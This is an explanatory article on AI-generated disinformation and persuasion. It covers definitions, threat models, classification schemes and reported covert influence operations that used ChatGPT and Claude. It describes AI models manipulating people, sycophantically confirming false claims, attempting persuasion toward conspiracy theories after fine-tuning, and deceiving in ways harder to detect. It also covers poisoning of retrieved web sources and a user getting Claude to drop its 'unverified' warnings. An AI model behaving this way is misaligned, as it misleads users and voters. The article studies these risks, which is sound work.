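# AI-generated disinformation and automated persuasion: the threat models, how they are classified, and the evidence

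## What disinformation, persuasion and manipulation mean, and what a threat model contains

AI-generated disinformation is false or misleading material that people make with artificial intelligence and spread to deceive. AI persuasion is broader and includes any use of an AI system to change what someone believes or does, by honest means or not. Researchers took a serious interest in both once language models, programs that produce text in response to written instructions, could write a passable news story or hold a conversation.

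Deceptive campaigns are much older than AI models. In the 1980s the Soviet Union spread the claim that the US government had created HIV in a laboratory. A 2005 study found that 27% of African Americans still believed it, though this does not show how many of them did so because of the Soviet campaign. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (Goldstein, Sastry et al., 2023) recounts that case and adds that Meta and Twitter had removed well over a hundred covert campaigns since 2016, from dozens of countries. Most of the interesting questions about AI are therefore about what a model adds to existing practices and whether it creates new ways of misleading people. Answering them requires some vocabulary, which writers in the field do not all use in the same way.

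### False content and hidden senders

The European Commission's *Online disinformation*, a policy page, defines disinformation as false or misleading content that someone spreads to deceive, or to secure economic or political gain, and that may cause public harm. Misinformation is false or misleading content that people share without harmful intent. A comparison of EU rules and platform policies, EDMO's *Defining Disinformation across EU and VLOP Policies* (2024), found much the same elements in most European definitions: falsehood or misleadingness, potential harm, intent, and a possible gain. (EDMO is the European Digital Media Observatory, a body of fact-checkers and academics; VLOPs are very large online platforms.)

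Disinformation and misinformation differ in intent, so the same sentence can be either, depending on who spreads it. Someone who invents a story about a closed polling station spreads disinformation, while a neighbour who believes it and passes it on spreads misinformation. The effect on the next reader may be the same.

Propaganda is a looser and older term. Goldstein and colleagues use it for a deliberate attempt to shape perceptions and direct behaviour in the interest of whoever is behind it, which need not involve lying or hiding. They define an influence operation as a covert or deceptive effort to influence the opinions of a target audience, whether or not the message is true. Accounts run by Russia's Internet Research Agency posed as Black Americans and as conservative activists. A post from such an account could quote a real news report word for word and still deceive readers about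 who was talking to them and why. A campaign can also pay for fake engagement to make a genuine post by a real person look popular, and fact-checking the text alone would reveal neither deception.

Disinformation campaigns are influence operations that spread falsehoods, and *AI and the Future of Disinformation Campaigns*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), treats them that way. An influence operation doesn't have to convince anyone. Some aim to get people who already agree to act. In 2016, for example, the Internet Research Agency used Facebook to organise both a protest and a counter-protest outside an Islamic centre in Houston. Others only try to distract, filling people's feeds so that an awkward story gets less attention.

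### Persuasion, manipulation and two sorts of harm

The terms so far describe the sender and the content, while a second set describes how the recipient is influenced. In *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024) distinguish coercion, exploitation and persuasion as forms of influence. Coercion uses incentives a person cannot realistically refuse, such as a threat of violence. Exploitation takes unjust advantage of someone's circumstances. Persuasion shapes a belief or an action in a way that the target could, at least in theory, resist. Some philosophers count threats as persuasion, and others reserve the word for honest argument. El-Sayed and colleagues' definition falls between these views, covering both good and bad methods but not coercion.

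On their definition, rational persuasion is output likely to shape, reinforce or change someone's behaviour, beliefs or preferences by giving them relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulative output is likely to have the same effects, but by exploiting biases and mental shortcuts or misrepresenting information, in ways likely to subvert or degrade the person's decision-making. For example, people tend to feel a loss more keenly than an equal gain, so a sales chatbot might describe every alternative to its product as a loss for the customer. King (2026), in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, a Google DeepMind announcement, contrasts a model that gives someone the facts for a healthcare decision with one that uses fear to push them into a bad decision.

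Deception is a kind of manipulation that plants a false belief. Manipulation doesn't require deception, since playing on someone's guilt may not give them any false beliefs. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, keep this scheme and distinguish manipulation from coercion and nudging. Coercion forcibly narrows a person's options, while nudging changes how the options are presented, for example by ticking a box on a form in advance.

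A standard philosophical account, which El-Sayed and colleagues quote, defines manipulation as intentional and covert. Their own definition for AI output omits both words and depends only on what the output is likely to do. That seems sensible for language models, because a researcher can label a reply manipulative without first settling whether a model can intend anything. But Akbulut and colleagues write of "deliberately" getting round a person's reason, so whether manipulation requires intent is not quite settled.

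The line between manipulation and honest persuasion is also blurry. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, defines manipulation as influence without the target's full awareness or understanding, but acknowledges that researchers disagree about how to distinguish it from legitimate influence. El-Sayed and colleagues give the example of a fitness coach who cites good evidence for exercise but also shames the client's body. Most real conversations are probably mixed like this. An experiment that shows people changed their minds after talking to a chatbot has measured persuasion, but finding out how much of it was manipulation takes further work.

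Manipulation can involve both process harm and outcome harm. Suppose a chatbot plays on a man's fear of heart disease to sell him a supplement. Both DeepMind papers hold that trying to get around his judgement wrongs him in itself, though other considerations might sometimes outweigh that wrong. This is process harm, and Akbulut and colleagues count it even if he closes the window and buys nothing. If he buys the supplement, stops taking his prescribed medicine and falls ill, that is outcome harm. Rational persuasion can also lead to outcome harm. El-Sayed and colleagues imagine a model that argues someone into a healthier diet, after which the person develops an eating disorder.

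Counting clumsy attempts at manipulation that fool nobody is useful in practice, even if they may do little harm, because a developer can observe how a model behaves before release but not what will later happen to its users. In their experiments, Akbulut and colleagues accordingly use the frequency of manipulative cues (propensity) as a proxy for process harm and the change in people's beliefs and behaviour (efficacy) as a proxy for outcome harm.

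### Why text is cheap and conversation easy to automate

A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function whose adjustable numbers, called weights, can run to hundreds of billions or more. In pre-training, developers run immense quantities of text through the model and adjust its weights until it predicts the next word well. Post-training then turns this text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions and declines some of them. Developers do this by training the model further on chosen examples (fine-tuning), or by scoring its outputs and adjusting it so that high-scoring kinds become more likely (reinforcement learning). A prompt is the input the finished model receives, including any standing instructions from the company whose product uses it. A propagandist can therefore steer a model by prompting it or, if its weights are available for download, by fine-tuning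 it. In 2022 a researcher fine-tuned a public model on posts from the forum 4chan and used it to publish more than 30,000 posts there in three days.

Goldstein and colleagues put the saving into a formula. Say a person earning a wage *w* can write *L_h* posts an hour, so that each post costs *w / L_h*. The same person could instead review machine-written posts, at *L_r* an hour, and keep the usable share *p*. Each usable post then costs *w / (p × L_r)*, plus a computing cost small enough to ignore when the campaign uses an existing public model. The machine is cheaper whenever

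*L_r / L_h > 1 / p*

If one AI-generated draft in five is usable, reviewing drafts saves time as long as the reviewer can read more than five in the time it takes to write one post. One in five was a modest assumption for the models of 2022. Reviewers need to discard far fewer drafts from current models, at least for short posts.

To hold a conversation, a language model needs only a program that feeds the exchange so far back into it, so that it can produce each reply without a human operator. Many such exchanges can run at once. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study in which people, after five minutes of conversation, mistook text from OpenAI's GPT-4o for a human's 77% of the time. El-Sayed and colleagues think live exchange changes the risk because a model can adjust its approach to each answer and, over a long acquaintance, influence someone in steps too small to notice.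 There are also far too many conversations for people to review.

### The parts of a threat model

A threat model sets out how a capability, such as producing text cheaply or conversing without tiring, could lead to harm. The practice comes from cybersecurity, and in 2021 CSET urged platforms and AI researchers to adopt it for disinformation. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes threat modelling as a structured way to work out the pathways from a threat to harm.

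The chain begins with an actor or a cause, because some AI risks have no clear threat actor. For example, an assistant that repeats a falsehood from its training text may mislead many people without anyone intending it. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) therefore prefers the term "risk modeling", since "threat" suggests an enemy. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) defines a risk scenario as a sequence of causal steps from a source of risk to an actual harm, which also covers risks with or without a threat actor.

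The next element is the model's relevant capability, such as writing in the voice of a local or arguing with a stranger for an hour. It is followed by a route by which the output reaches an audience, an effect on that audience, and finally the harm. People often confuse the last two. Effects include a changed belief, a distracted public, or a loss of trust in news generally. The harm is whatever goes worse as a result, perhaps an election or somebody's health. Much of this chain lies outside the model. Goldstein and colleagues think a propagandist needs not only a capable model and access to it, but also the means to distribute its output and an audience open to influence. Meta makes a similar point about catastrophic risks in its safety framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), where it describes the model as one of many elements in a long pathway.

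Uplift is the difference between the chain with the model and the chain without it. In an uplift study, researchers give some people a model and compare their performance on a task with a baseline, such as performance on the same task with only internet search. Without a baseline, it is easy to credit AI with work that a propagandist could have done without it.

### A worked example

Take an invented case. A town is about to elect a mayor, and a political consultant sets up a fake local newspaper online.

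| Part | In the example | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | A consultant whose client, a landowner, wants the mayor out | The client will not pay, or the consultant fears prosecution |
| Capability | A model writes thirty stories a day: accurate reports on school sports and council meetings, and one invention, that the mayor sold public land to a cousin | The model declines, or the story mentions a street the town does not have |
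| Route | A website, plus fake residents who post its links in local Facebook groups | Facebook removes the accounts, or hardly anyone clicks |
| Effect | Some of the mayor's supporters believe the story and stay at home | Readers doubt it, or only the mayor's opponents believe it |
| Harm | The mayor loses an election that honest campaigning would have won | The margin is far larger than the number of votes the story moved |

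The land story is disinformation, but a resident who shares it in good faith spreads misinformation. The sports reports are true, but they are part of the influence operation because they are there to make the site look real. The consultant could once have done all this with a couple of hired writers and several months. The model's uplift is that it saves him most of the wages and the time.

How much that matters depends on the other links. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) gives a calculation for biological attacks that also applies to any other chain in which every stage must succeed. The overall chance of success is *P = p₁ × p₂ × … × p_k*, where each *p* is the chance that a given kind of actor passes that stage. Expected harm in a year is *N × P × H*, where *N* is the number of attempts that year, *P* is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and *H* is the damage if it does.

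In this made-up example, the consultant has a 20% chance of getting a convincing site up in time without a model and an 80% chance with one. He then has a 10% chance of reaching enough voters, a 10% chance that enough of them react as he hopes, and a 10% chance that the race is close enough to matter. The model raises his overall chance from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 1,250, a fourfold uplift, but he will still almost certainly fail. If Facebook removes the fake residents before anyone sees a link, and the site has no other readers, his chance of reaching enough voters drops to zero, however well the site is written. Risk analysts call the search for such points bottleneck analysis.

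The number of attempts can also change. If five consultants a year would have tried this with hired writers and fifty try it with a model, the expected number of stolen elections rises fortyfold, from 0.001 to 0.04. A model might also run the fake residents, which would improve the route as well as the writing. These calculations make the method look somewhat better than it is, because they treat persuasion as either succeeding or failing, while a real audience shifts a little, or a few people in it shift a lot.

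A broken link prevents the harm at the end of that chain but does not undo what has already happened. If the story reached readers and the mayor won anyway, the site still deceived them, which is process harm. If a reporter exposes the site, some residents may also start to distrust the town's real newspaper. Goldstein and colleagues warn that campaigns can create suspicion of authentic sources even after detection. This is a different harm that arises through a different path, so it needs its own threat model.

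## Misuse, misalignment, or a problem of media and democracy: how researchers classify the threats

Researchers could classify the consultant's fake newspaper in several ways. It is the work of a domestic political actor, it depends on fake accounts, and it contains an invented story. It might also belong with the problems of towns whose real newspaper has weakened. All of these descriptions are accurate, and a taxonomy mostly reflects a decision about which to put first. That decision has practical effects because each label suggests a different person to stop or problem to fix.

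### Sorting campaigns by who, how and what

People who investigate influence operations often use the ABC scheme (actors, behaviour and content), which Camille François set out in 2019. The actor is whoever is really behind a campaign. Behaviour covers the techniques, such as automation or hiring "click farms", whose workers click on posts to make them look popular. Content is the message. Goldstein and colleagues explain that platforms check each separately because a campaign can be genuine in one respect and fake in another. For example, real activists may use automated accounts to seem more numerous without lying about who they are or what they want.

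They then used the scheme to predict what language models would change. Cheaper text would attract more actors and help firms that run campaigns for hire. Operators could do more testing of messages on one platform before moving them to another, or set chatbots to argue with people one to one. The text would have fewer of the language mistakes that reveal a foreign writer. It would also be harder to trace, since investigators often find campaigns by spotting the same text pasted into many posts, and a model can word every post differently.

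These predictions came from a year's collaboration between OpenAI, the Stanford Internet Observatory and CSET, including a two-day workshop with 30 experts in October 2021, a year before ChatGPT. Goldstein and colleagues call the exercise speculative and acknowledge that several of them worked for AI developers. They left out images, video and censorship, and did not study any particular country or group. A larger omission is that their scheme has no natural place for an assistant that misleads people by mistake, because they chose to study influence operations, which have an actor behind them.

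Marchal, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Misuse*, started from reported cases instead. They gathered 191 cases from media reports published between January 2023 and March 2024, using a keyword search and a tool that scans social media, blogs and news sites. Two team members read each report independently, and the team revised its categories as new patterns appeared. Some of the tactics they identified exploit a model's capabilities. These include impersonation (acting as a real person), sockpuppeting (inventing people) and falsification (fabricating events or documents). Other tactics attack the model itself, for instance by poisoning its training data with corrupted examples.

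Nearly nine in ten cases exploited a model's ordinary abilities, and most required little technical skill. The most common goal was to influence public opinion (27% of cases), followed by profit (21%) and fraud (18%). But these figures also depend on what the news covers. Journalists are more likely to write about a fake recording of a politician than about an inconspicuous network of accounts, and they cannot report a covert campaign that nobody has discovered.

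Marchal and colleagues also count only deliberate use. If a model invents a fact and no discernible actor is involved, the case falls outside their definition. Citing their data to show that AI disinformation is mainly the work of bad actors would therefore be circular, although we can still learn a good deal from them about what bad actors do.

### Sorting by what happens in the conversation

The person behind the message matters much less in El-Sayed and colleagues' taxonomy, which sorts AI persuasion by its psychological mechanism. They name six:

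- trust and rapport
- anthropomorphism, where people attribute human traits to the model
- personalisation
- deception and lack of transparency
- manipulative strategies, such as fearmongering or making someone doubt their own sense of reality
- changes to the choice environment, such as setting a default or leaving out relevant facts

Under each mechanism, they list model features that contribute to it. Those for trust and rapport include flattery and sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users whether or not they are right.

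El-Sayed and colleagues also rank the mechanisms by risk of process harm. Deception and manipulative strategies rank highest, and personalisation ranks lowest because fitting a sound argument to someone's interests does not bypass their judgement. Personalisation can still make other methods more effective, as when a model aims frightening messages at an anxious person. They say the ranking is "not an exact science" and use it only to decide which mechanisms to tackle first.

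This classification would put a scammer's chatbot in the same category as a companion app that makes a lonely user feel guilty for logging off. That is more useful to developers, who can test a model for guilt-tripping without knowing why anyone would want it, than to the police.

The list came from a literature review and workshops with academics in fields such as philosophy, linguistics, neuroscience and economics. El-Sayed and colleagues kept only mechanisms that existing research clearly links to persuasion. Much of that research concerns people persuading other people or interacting with robots, so some of the mechanisms are plausible but have not been measured in chatbots. The researchers focus mainly on text, do not claim to be exhaustive and do not cover measures for governments and regulators. They also say little about how a message reaches an audience, which matters a great deal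 for a fake newspaper but hardly at all for a private conversation.

### Sorting by cause

In *The AI Risk Repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) collected other researchers' categories of AI risk. The March 2026 version of their database, kept at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, held 1,725 risks from 74 documents. They found the documents through expert recommendations and a systematic search that returned more than 17,000 articles.

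Each risk with enough detail gets three causal labels. Entity records whether a human or an AI system causes the risk, intent records whether the outcome was expected, and timing records whether the risk occurs before or after deployment, when people start using the system. Each label has an "other" option for unclear or mixed cases. Slattery and colleagues attribute 42% of the risks to AI systems and 38% to humans, and they classify 35% as intentional and 35% as unintentional. These percentages measure how often writers list a kind of risk, not how often the harm occurs.

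A second scheme in the repository sorts the same risks by type of hazard or harm and puts AI influence in at least four categories, only one of which is misuse. Falsehoods that a model produces inadvertently come under misinformation, as does the loss of a shared sense of reality, while large-scale disinformation campaigns come under malicious actors and misuse. Emotional dependence on a chatbot comes under human-computer interaction, and a system that manipulates people in pursuit of its own goals comes under AI safety failures.

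Slattery and colleagues excluded from the repository documents in languages other than English and documents about a single category of risk, so a taxonomy devoted entirely to influence operations would not qualify. They did not record how likely or severe each risk is, and have not tested whether outsiders would assign the same labels. They also acknowledge that choosing between human and AI causes is a simplification, since many risks arise from the two together.

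The *International AI Safety Report 2026* divides risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. A legal commentary, Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, describes malfunctions as cases where systems fail or operate outside their intended limits, and systemic risks as broader harms to society from widespread deployment. The report places "influence and manipulation" only under malicious use, alongside cyberattacks and biological weapons.

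The section covers more than that placement suggests. It includes unintended harms, such as dependence on AI, and refers readers to the sections on loss of control, which is a malfunction, and on human autonomy, which is a systemic risk. It focuses mainly on misuse but notes that much of the same evidence applies to the other risks. I would not treat the heading as a finding about where most of the danger lies.

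 The heading reflects the focus its writers chose.

More than 30 writers produced the assessment by synthesising published research, with technical feedback from a panel nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations. It makes no policy recommendations. The 2026 edition is narrower than its predecessor and concentrates on risks from the most capable models. That scope leaves much more room for how models can affect people's beliefs than for the condition of newspapers, parties and electoral authorities.

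### The case for each classification

The taxonomies rest on three broader views of where the fault lies. The first treats AI disinformation as misuse, in which a person uses a model to do harm. The second treats it as misalignment, in which the model pursues aims or has habits that its developers and users did not intend. The third treats it as a structural risk, which arises from how AI changes media, markets or politics and for which no single actor is responsible.

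**Misuse.** A letter urging people to vote against a new tax is ordinary politics when a party volunteer writes it, but part of an influence operation when a foreign agency sends it under a false name. The wording may be identical, so training on wording alone can't teach a model to help the volunteer and refuse the agency. The two differ in who the customer is, how many accounts they run and what they do with the text. An AI company can observe some of this, and it can suspend accounts, warn social media platforms and pass evidence to the authorities without taking a useful tool away from the volunteer. People also respond to deterrence in a way that models do not, so a consultant planning such an operation may drop it for fear of prosecution.

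Many known cases fit the misuse view well. Marchal and colleagues include automated phone calls that imitated President Biden's voice, apparently to keep people in New Hampshire from voting. These calls can be explained without assuming that the AI had goals of its own.

A company cannot monitor or suspend a propagandist who downloads a model's weights and runs it privately. Goldstein and colleagues add that firms selling influence campaigns often look like ordinary marketing agencies, which have good reasons to use a language model. Marchal and colleagues found political campaigns using undisclosed AI images to flatter their own candidates, a deceptive use that often complies with a tool's terms of service.

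**Misalignment.** Sometimes the model misleads its own user, without anyone misusing it. If this tendency comes from training, every copy of the model has it, and it can appear in millions of conversations with people who only wanted help. Banning users would not fix this, but a change to the training could remove the tendency everywhere at once.

Such habits could plausibly arise from reinforcement learning, in which the scores often come from people who rate a model's answers. People tend to like agreement and confidence, so the model may learn to please them rather than inform them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites research suggesting that this kind of training can reward manipulation.

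Chang, Ho and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Persuasion*, note that earlier experiments mostly told models to persuade, which assumes misuse, so they tested a model without that instruction. Using a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, they simulated users who doubted each of 600 claims and counted how often the model's first reply tried to persuade them. They then fine-tuned the model on about a thousand arguments on harmless topics, after removing the deliberately deceptive ones. The share of first replies that tried to persuade rose from 23% to 59% for conspiracy claims, and from zero to 4% for flagrantly harmful claims, such as one recommending kidnapping.

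A company that trains a sales assistant could therefore end up with one that argues for conspiracy theories. The experiment does not show that anyone would believe it, since the users were simulated and the researchers counted attempts to persuade them. It also tested only one small model. Chang and colleagues saw no consistent increase in these attempts when they adjusted the model's internal activity towards traits such as sycophancy without retraining it. The effect therefore seems to depend on how developers change the model.

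Retraining is a limited remedy. Developers must decide what is true before they can reward true answers, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that such training can backfire by rewarding deception that is harder to detect. A model that never misled its own users could still write posts for the consultant.

**Media and democracy.** A false claim does most of its damage when it reaches many people, when they have no better source, and when someone powerful wants it to spread. AI developers control little of this. Goldstein and colleagues think a propagandist needs a model, access to it, a way to distribute the content, and an effect on people's beliefs. Developers mainly control the first two. Distribution depends largely on platforms, which could, for example, require proof that an account belongs to a real person. Beliefs depend on schools, the press and much else.

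Demand from politicians is a further difficulty. In 2020 Facebook suspended fake personas linked to Brazilian lawmakers and to President Jair Bolsonaro and his sons. In a case Marchal and colleagues collected, consultants for a Philadelphia sheriff used AI to fabricate flattering news stories for her campaign website. If one AI company refuses to produce such material, a politician can buy it from another supplier or pay people to write it, as politicians did before.

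The "liar's dividend" may be the best example of this view. It is the benefit that dishonest people gain from general doubt about what is real, as when a politician dismisses an embarrassing recording as AI-generated. The excuse can work even if the recording is authentic, so changing how a model is trained or who can use it would not prevent this. Marchal and colleagues conclude that deception which exploits people's ordinary expectations needs remedies aimed at people as well as technology. They suggest "prebunking", or teaching people to recognise a manipulative technique before they meet it.

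This view is least convincing when the chatbot itself delivers the message. Goldstein and colleagues' four requirements fit cases where one company's model writes the text and another company's platform distributes it. A company whose assistant answers voters directly does both, so it can't leave distribution to another company.

### One wrong date, three causes

In another invented case, a popular chatbot tells several thousand residents of a rural county that Tuesday's election is on Wednesday. Some of them turn up a day late and lose their vote, and that harm is the same whatever caused the wrong answer.

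Suppose a foreign agency planted the claim. It set up dozens of websites that looked like local community pages, all giving the wrong date, and the chatbot found them when it searched the web. This is misuse, and it fits the ABC scheme easily: the actor is the agency, the behaviour is seeding the web with false local sites, and the content is the date. In Marchal and colleagues' terms it is closest to an attack on the system, although the agency tampered with what the model retrieves before answering, not with its training data. Slattery and colleagues would label it human, intentional and after deployment.

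However, monitoring the chatbot's users, the usual remedy for misuse, would reveal only confused voters, because the agency never needed an account with the AI company. The company instead has to change which sources the chatbot relies on, and governments have to deal with the agency.

Suppose instead that no agency was involved, but the county's previous election was on a Wednesday. Residents ask the chatbot to confirm that it is Wednesday again, and the chatbot agrees because its training rewarded answers that users liked. This is misalignment, and El-Sayed and colleagues would call the feature sycophancy. Marchal and colleagues' taxonomy has no category for it. The repository's labels would be AI and unintentional, but the timing is hard to label because the flaw arose during training and the harm came after release.

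In the last version, the county moved the election from Wednesday to Tuesday at short notice, and the chatbot still gave the old date. The error by itself is a malfunction. It becomes a problem of media and democracy because the county has no newspaper or radio station of its own, so many people had no other source. Elsewhere, a reporter might have noticed the mistake within a day, and most residents would have come across the right date anyway. A more accurate chatbot would fix this error, but the county would still have no local news outlet to catch the next one.

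| Cause | Evidence that would point to it | Who can repair it | What would not help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted claim (misuse) | The answer becomes correct when engineers exclude the false sites | The AI company, search engines and governments | Banning the chatbot's users |
| Training for approval (misalignment) | The chatbot gives the right date unless the user suggests the wrong one | The model's developer | Removing websites |
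| Ordinary error without local press (structural risk) | Every way of asking gets the same old date, and no local outlet corrects it | The election office and whoever funds local news, with the AI company correcting the answer | Looking for a culprit |

### When a case fits two classes

Real cases may not fit a single category. A foreign agency could spread a rumour that the vote was on Wednesday, and the chatbot could then confirm it when residents asked leading questions. That would be misuse of a misaligned model, and removing either cause might prevent most of the harm. The ordinary error can also be partly misalignment, for example if the chatbot had no reliable date but stated one confidently because raters in training preferred confident answers.

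An experiment by Akbulut and colleagues shows how hard it is to distinguish misuse from misalignment. In one condition, they gave a model a hidden goal and told it to use specific manipulative techniques. In another, they gave it the hidden goal without the techniques and told it not to deceive people or invent misinformation. If the model manipulates people in the second condition, it does so without being asked, which suggests misalignment. But it was also given a goal to hide from the user, which resembles misuse. A similar ambiguity arises when a shop tells its AI assistant to push one brand without saying how.

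Whether a companion app counts as misaligned depends on whose intentions are the standard. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites several studies in which products that developers had optimised for engagement fostered psychological dependence. These models may have worked as the companies planned, since people kept using the apps, but they did not work as users wanted. If competition pushes every company to optimise for engagement, retraining one app will mostly send its users to another, so the problem is also partly structural.

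Classification affects who must act, but it matters less at the start of a crisis than one might expect. When someone first notices the wrong polling date, nobody knows the cause. The AI company can still direct every question about the election to the county's official page, and the election office can still contact voters. Both steps help in all three versions. The cause matters later, when a government considers sanctions, a developer decides whether to retrain its model, and a county decides whether to pay for a local news service.

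The classification also matters beforehand, because it determines what people look for. A company that regards manipulation purely as misuse will build tools to detect suspicious accounts. Those tools might catch the consultant, but they would not flag several thousand residents asking when to vote.

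## Covert influence operations that use AI: how they work and how far they spread

In 2023 Goldstein and colleagues forecast that language models would make propaganda cheaper, bring in new operators and improve the writing, but they had few real campaigns to check this against. There are now dozens of such campaigns. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, says it has exposed 30 covert influence operations in two and a half years, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). In September 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, described nine that had used its service. Both companies can read what operators type, so they sometimes see a campaign before it has an audience. They know much less about what happens after the material leaves their systems.

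The forecast has been fairly accurate about production. It is harder to tell whether AI has helped these operations reach more people, because most of the known ones reached hardly anyone and the exceptions relied heavily on older methods.

### What the writing costs

Musser (2023), in *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations*, estimated that a language model would start to save a propagandist money once roughly a quarter of its drafts were usable, and that a highly reliable one could cut the cost of producing content by up to 70%. These figures come from an economic model with assumed wages and reviewing speeds, so they are estimates of plausible savings rather than measurements from actual campaigns.

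They also cover only the content, and the operator still has to pay for accounts, advertising and staff. If writing takes up a fifth of a campaign's budget, a 70% saving on it cuts the total by 14%.

Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025), in *Generative propaganda*, came closer to a before-and-after test. They studied DCWeekly, a website with ties to Russia that posed as an American news outlet and started using an OpenAI model in 2023. The site then published more articles on a wider range of subjects. In a survey experiment with articles from both periods, the researchers found that the AI-assisted articles were as persuasive as the earlier ones.

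So the site seems to have raised its output without making its articles worse. But this is one website, and something else may have changed at the same time. A campaign that has just received more money might both adopt AI and publish more. The survey also showed the articles to people who might never have seen them otherwise.

### Who uses the models

Goldstein and colleagues expected language models to help firms that run campaigns for hire by making text cheaper to produce, and such firms appear repeatedly in the companies' reports. Anthropic found that one of them, the French digital advertising agency LKM Company, had used Claude to fill about 70 fake news sites, each paired with an account on X, while more than 250 other X accounts commented on the stories. The sites published at least 8,913 articles, or roughly 127 per site, in about 20 languages.

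Some of the articles were new. For others, the agency had Claude rewrite a real journalist's story with a political slant, sometimes with opposite slants for different audiences. The agency seems to have had no politics of its own. It published 318 articles about the Democratic Republic of Congo, mostly favourable to its government. Anthropic suspects that a customer had a stake in the country's conflict with Rwanda, but it could not identify the customer and found no sign that a government directed the work.

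Other operations were much smaller. One person in Kenya had Claude write tweets in batches of 50, praising the energy minister for stopping a rise in electricity prices, and used the same method to advertise retail brands. In Bangladesh, one person wrote a program that asked Claude for 15 headlines, three invented stories and 15 picture descriptions at a time. The operation produced at least 300 stories supporting the Awami League, which lost power in 2024, as material for videos and livestreams. The operator, who targeted rural supporters with limited literacy, wrote, "No one knows the news is fake."

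A small group could invent 300 stories without a model, but the new part seems to be that one person could keep producing them all with little supervision once the program was running.

States still use human staff for influence operations. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement who edited status reports on what the user called "cyber special operations". The reports suggested that at least several hundred people worked on these operations, using thousands of fake accounts on scores of platforms. A government that can already pay hundreds of people probably gains proportionally less from AI-generated text than one person in rural Bangladesh does.

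### Where the model fits in

Operators use models at nearly every stage of an operation, including some that have little to do with writing propaganda. At the planning stage, three accounts that Anthropic traced to Iranian state propaganda bodies used Claude to draft campaign plans, manuals, fake personas and lists of targets. They also used it to organise the Supreme Leader's funeral. Anthropic thinks this work would otherwise have needed a fully staffed office.

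A refusal at this stage does not necessarily stop a campaign. The Chinese user asked ChatGPT to plan an operation against Japan's prime minister, and the model declined, but later status reports suggested that the operation had gone ahead without it.

Writing and translation are the most obvious uses. Anthropic removed four accounts whose users were producing material for Russian state media. One user, a former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova, part of Russia's state-run Sputnik news network, turned local news, polls and opposition posts into Russian-language articles. The articles appeared on the outlet's Telegram channel and on the state news agency RIA Novosti. Another user wrote articles in Latin American Spanish, and a third prepared captions and voiceover scripts for television.

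Much of the former editor's work was ordinary subediting, but it also included spreading invented claims about Moldova's president before the September 2025 election. Related outlets then repeated the stories so that the claims appeared independently confirmed. In a case tied to Russian state media, Claude marked some claims as unverified, and the user told it to remove the warnings and present everything as fact.

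The next step is to give the text a believable author. The French agency signed its articles with the names of invented journalists. An Iranian operation also invented seven writers, but pitched their work to real publications. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that the Iranian operators used ChatGPT to polish long articles about the conflict between the United States and Iran and to write to editors. Roughly a dozen outlets published or republished nearly 100 of the articles.

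Operators mostly post the content outside the model, through accounts they already control. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) covers two clusters of ChatGPT accounts that probably originated in China. One cluster generated comments blaming AI data centres for rising electricity bills, written as if by Americans from various backgrounds. Fake accounts posted these comments on X alongside links to genuine news stories. The other cluster generated cartoons attacking US tariffs, and its operators told the model to include President Trump but not Xi Jinping.

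Operators also report to managers. Michigan Public's *OpenAI takes down covert operations tied to China and other countries* (2025) describes an earlier Chinese operation whose staff used ChatGPT to write a performance review of the campaign. The review described the steps they had taken to set up the operation, which closely matched what OpenAI saw the operation's accounts doing on social media.

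AI is sometimes only a minor part of an influence operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes the International Burke Institute, a supposed community of experts in Israel. Its website ranked countries by "sovereignty" in a way that flattered Russia. OpenAI checked 36 of the site's articles and found that 34 came from elsewhere on the internet, some credited to the wrong author. The operators used ChatGPT mainly for social media posts promoting the site.

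The same case is relevant to another part of the forecast, that better writing would make foreign campaigns harder to recognise. The operators told ChatGPT to hide any sign that they were Russian. But the website carried an article, not written by ChatGPT, that called Germany's former government "the Svetofor coalition". *Svetofor* is Russian for traffic light, and Germans call that combination of parties the traffic-light coalition. An older kind of machine translation had apparently left the word untranslated.

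Investigators found the French network partly because its sites had published almost identical articles about Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of one another. The sites also shared the same hosting. Models may have removed some of the linguistic clues that investigators used to rely on, but operators still leave other clues. These reports would not include an operation that left none.

### The Breakout Scale

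Both companies use the Breakout Scale to rate the reach of the campaigns they find. Ben Nimmo devised the scale for the Brookings Institution, a think tank, in 2020. It is based on whether a campaign spreads between online communities, between platforms, and from social media into the press or public life.

| Category | How far the campaign gets | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One | It stays in one community on one platform | The Kenyan tweets |
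| Two | It appears on several platforms but real users hardly pick it up, or it spreads between communities on a single platform | The French agency's news sites |
| Three | It appears on several platforms and reaches real users on them | The International Burke Institute, at the lower end |
| Four | Media outside social networks carry it | The Iranian operation's planted articles |
| Five | A politician, celebrity or other prominent person amplifies or responds to it | A Russian hoax in Peru, described below |
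| Six | It leads to a change of policy or other concrete action, or carries a call for violence | An invented case: a government closes a border because of a forged document |

The scale is practical because an investigator can apply it without knowing what anybody believes. For the same reason, its main limitation is that it doesn't show whether a post persuaded anyone, since a post can also spread widely because people are laughing at it.

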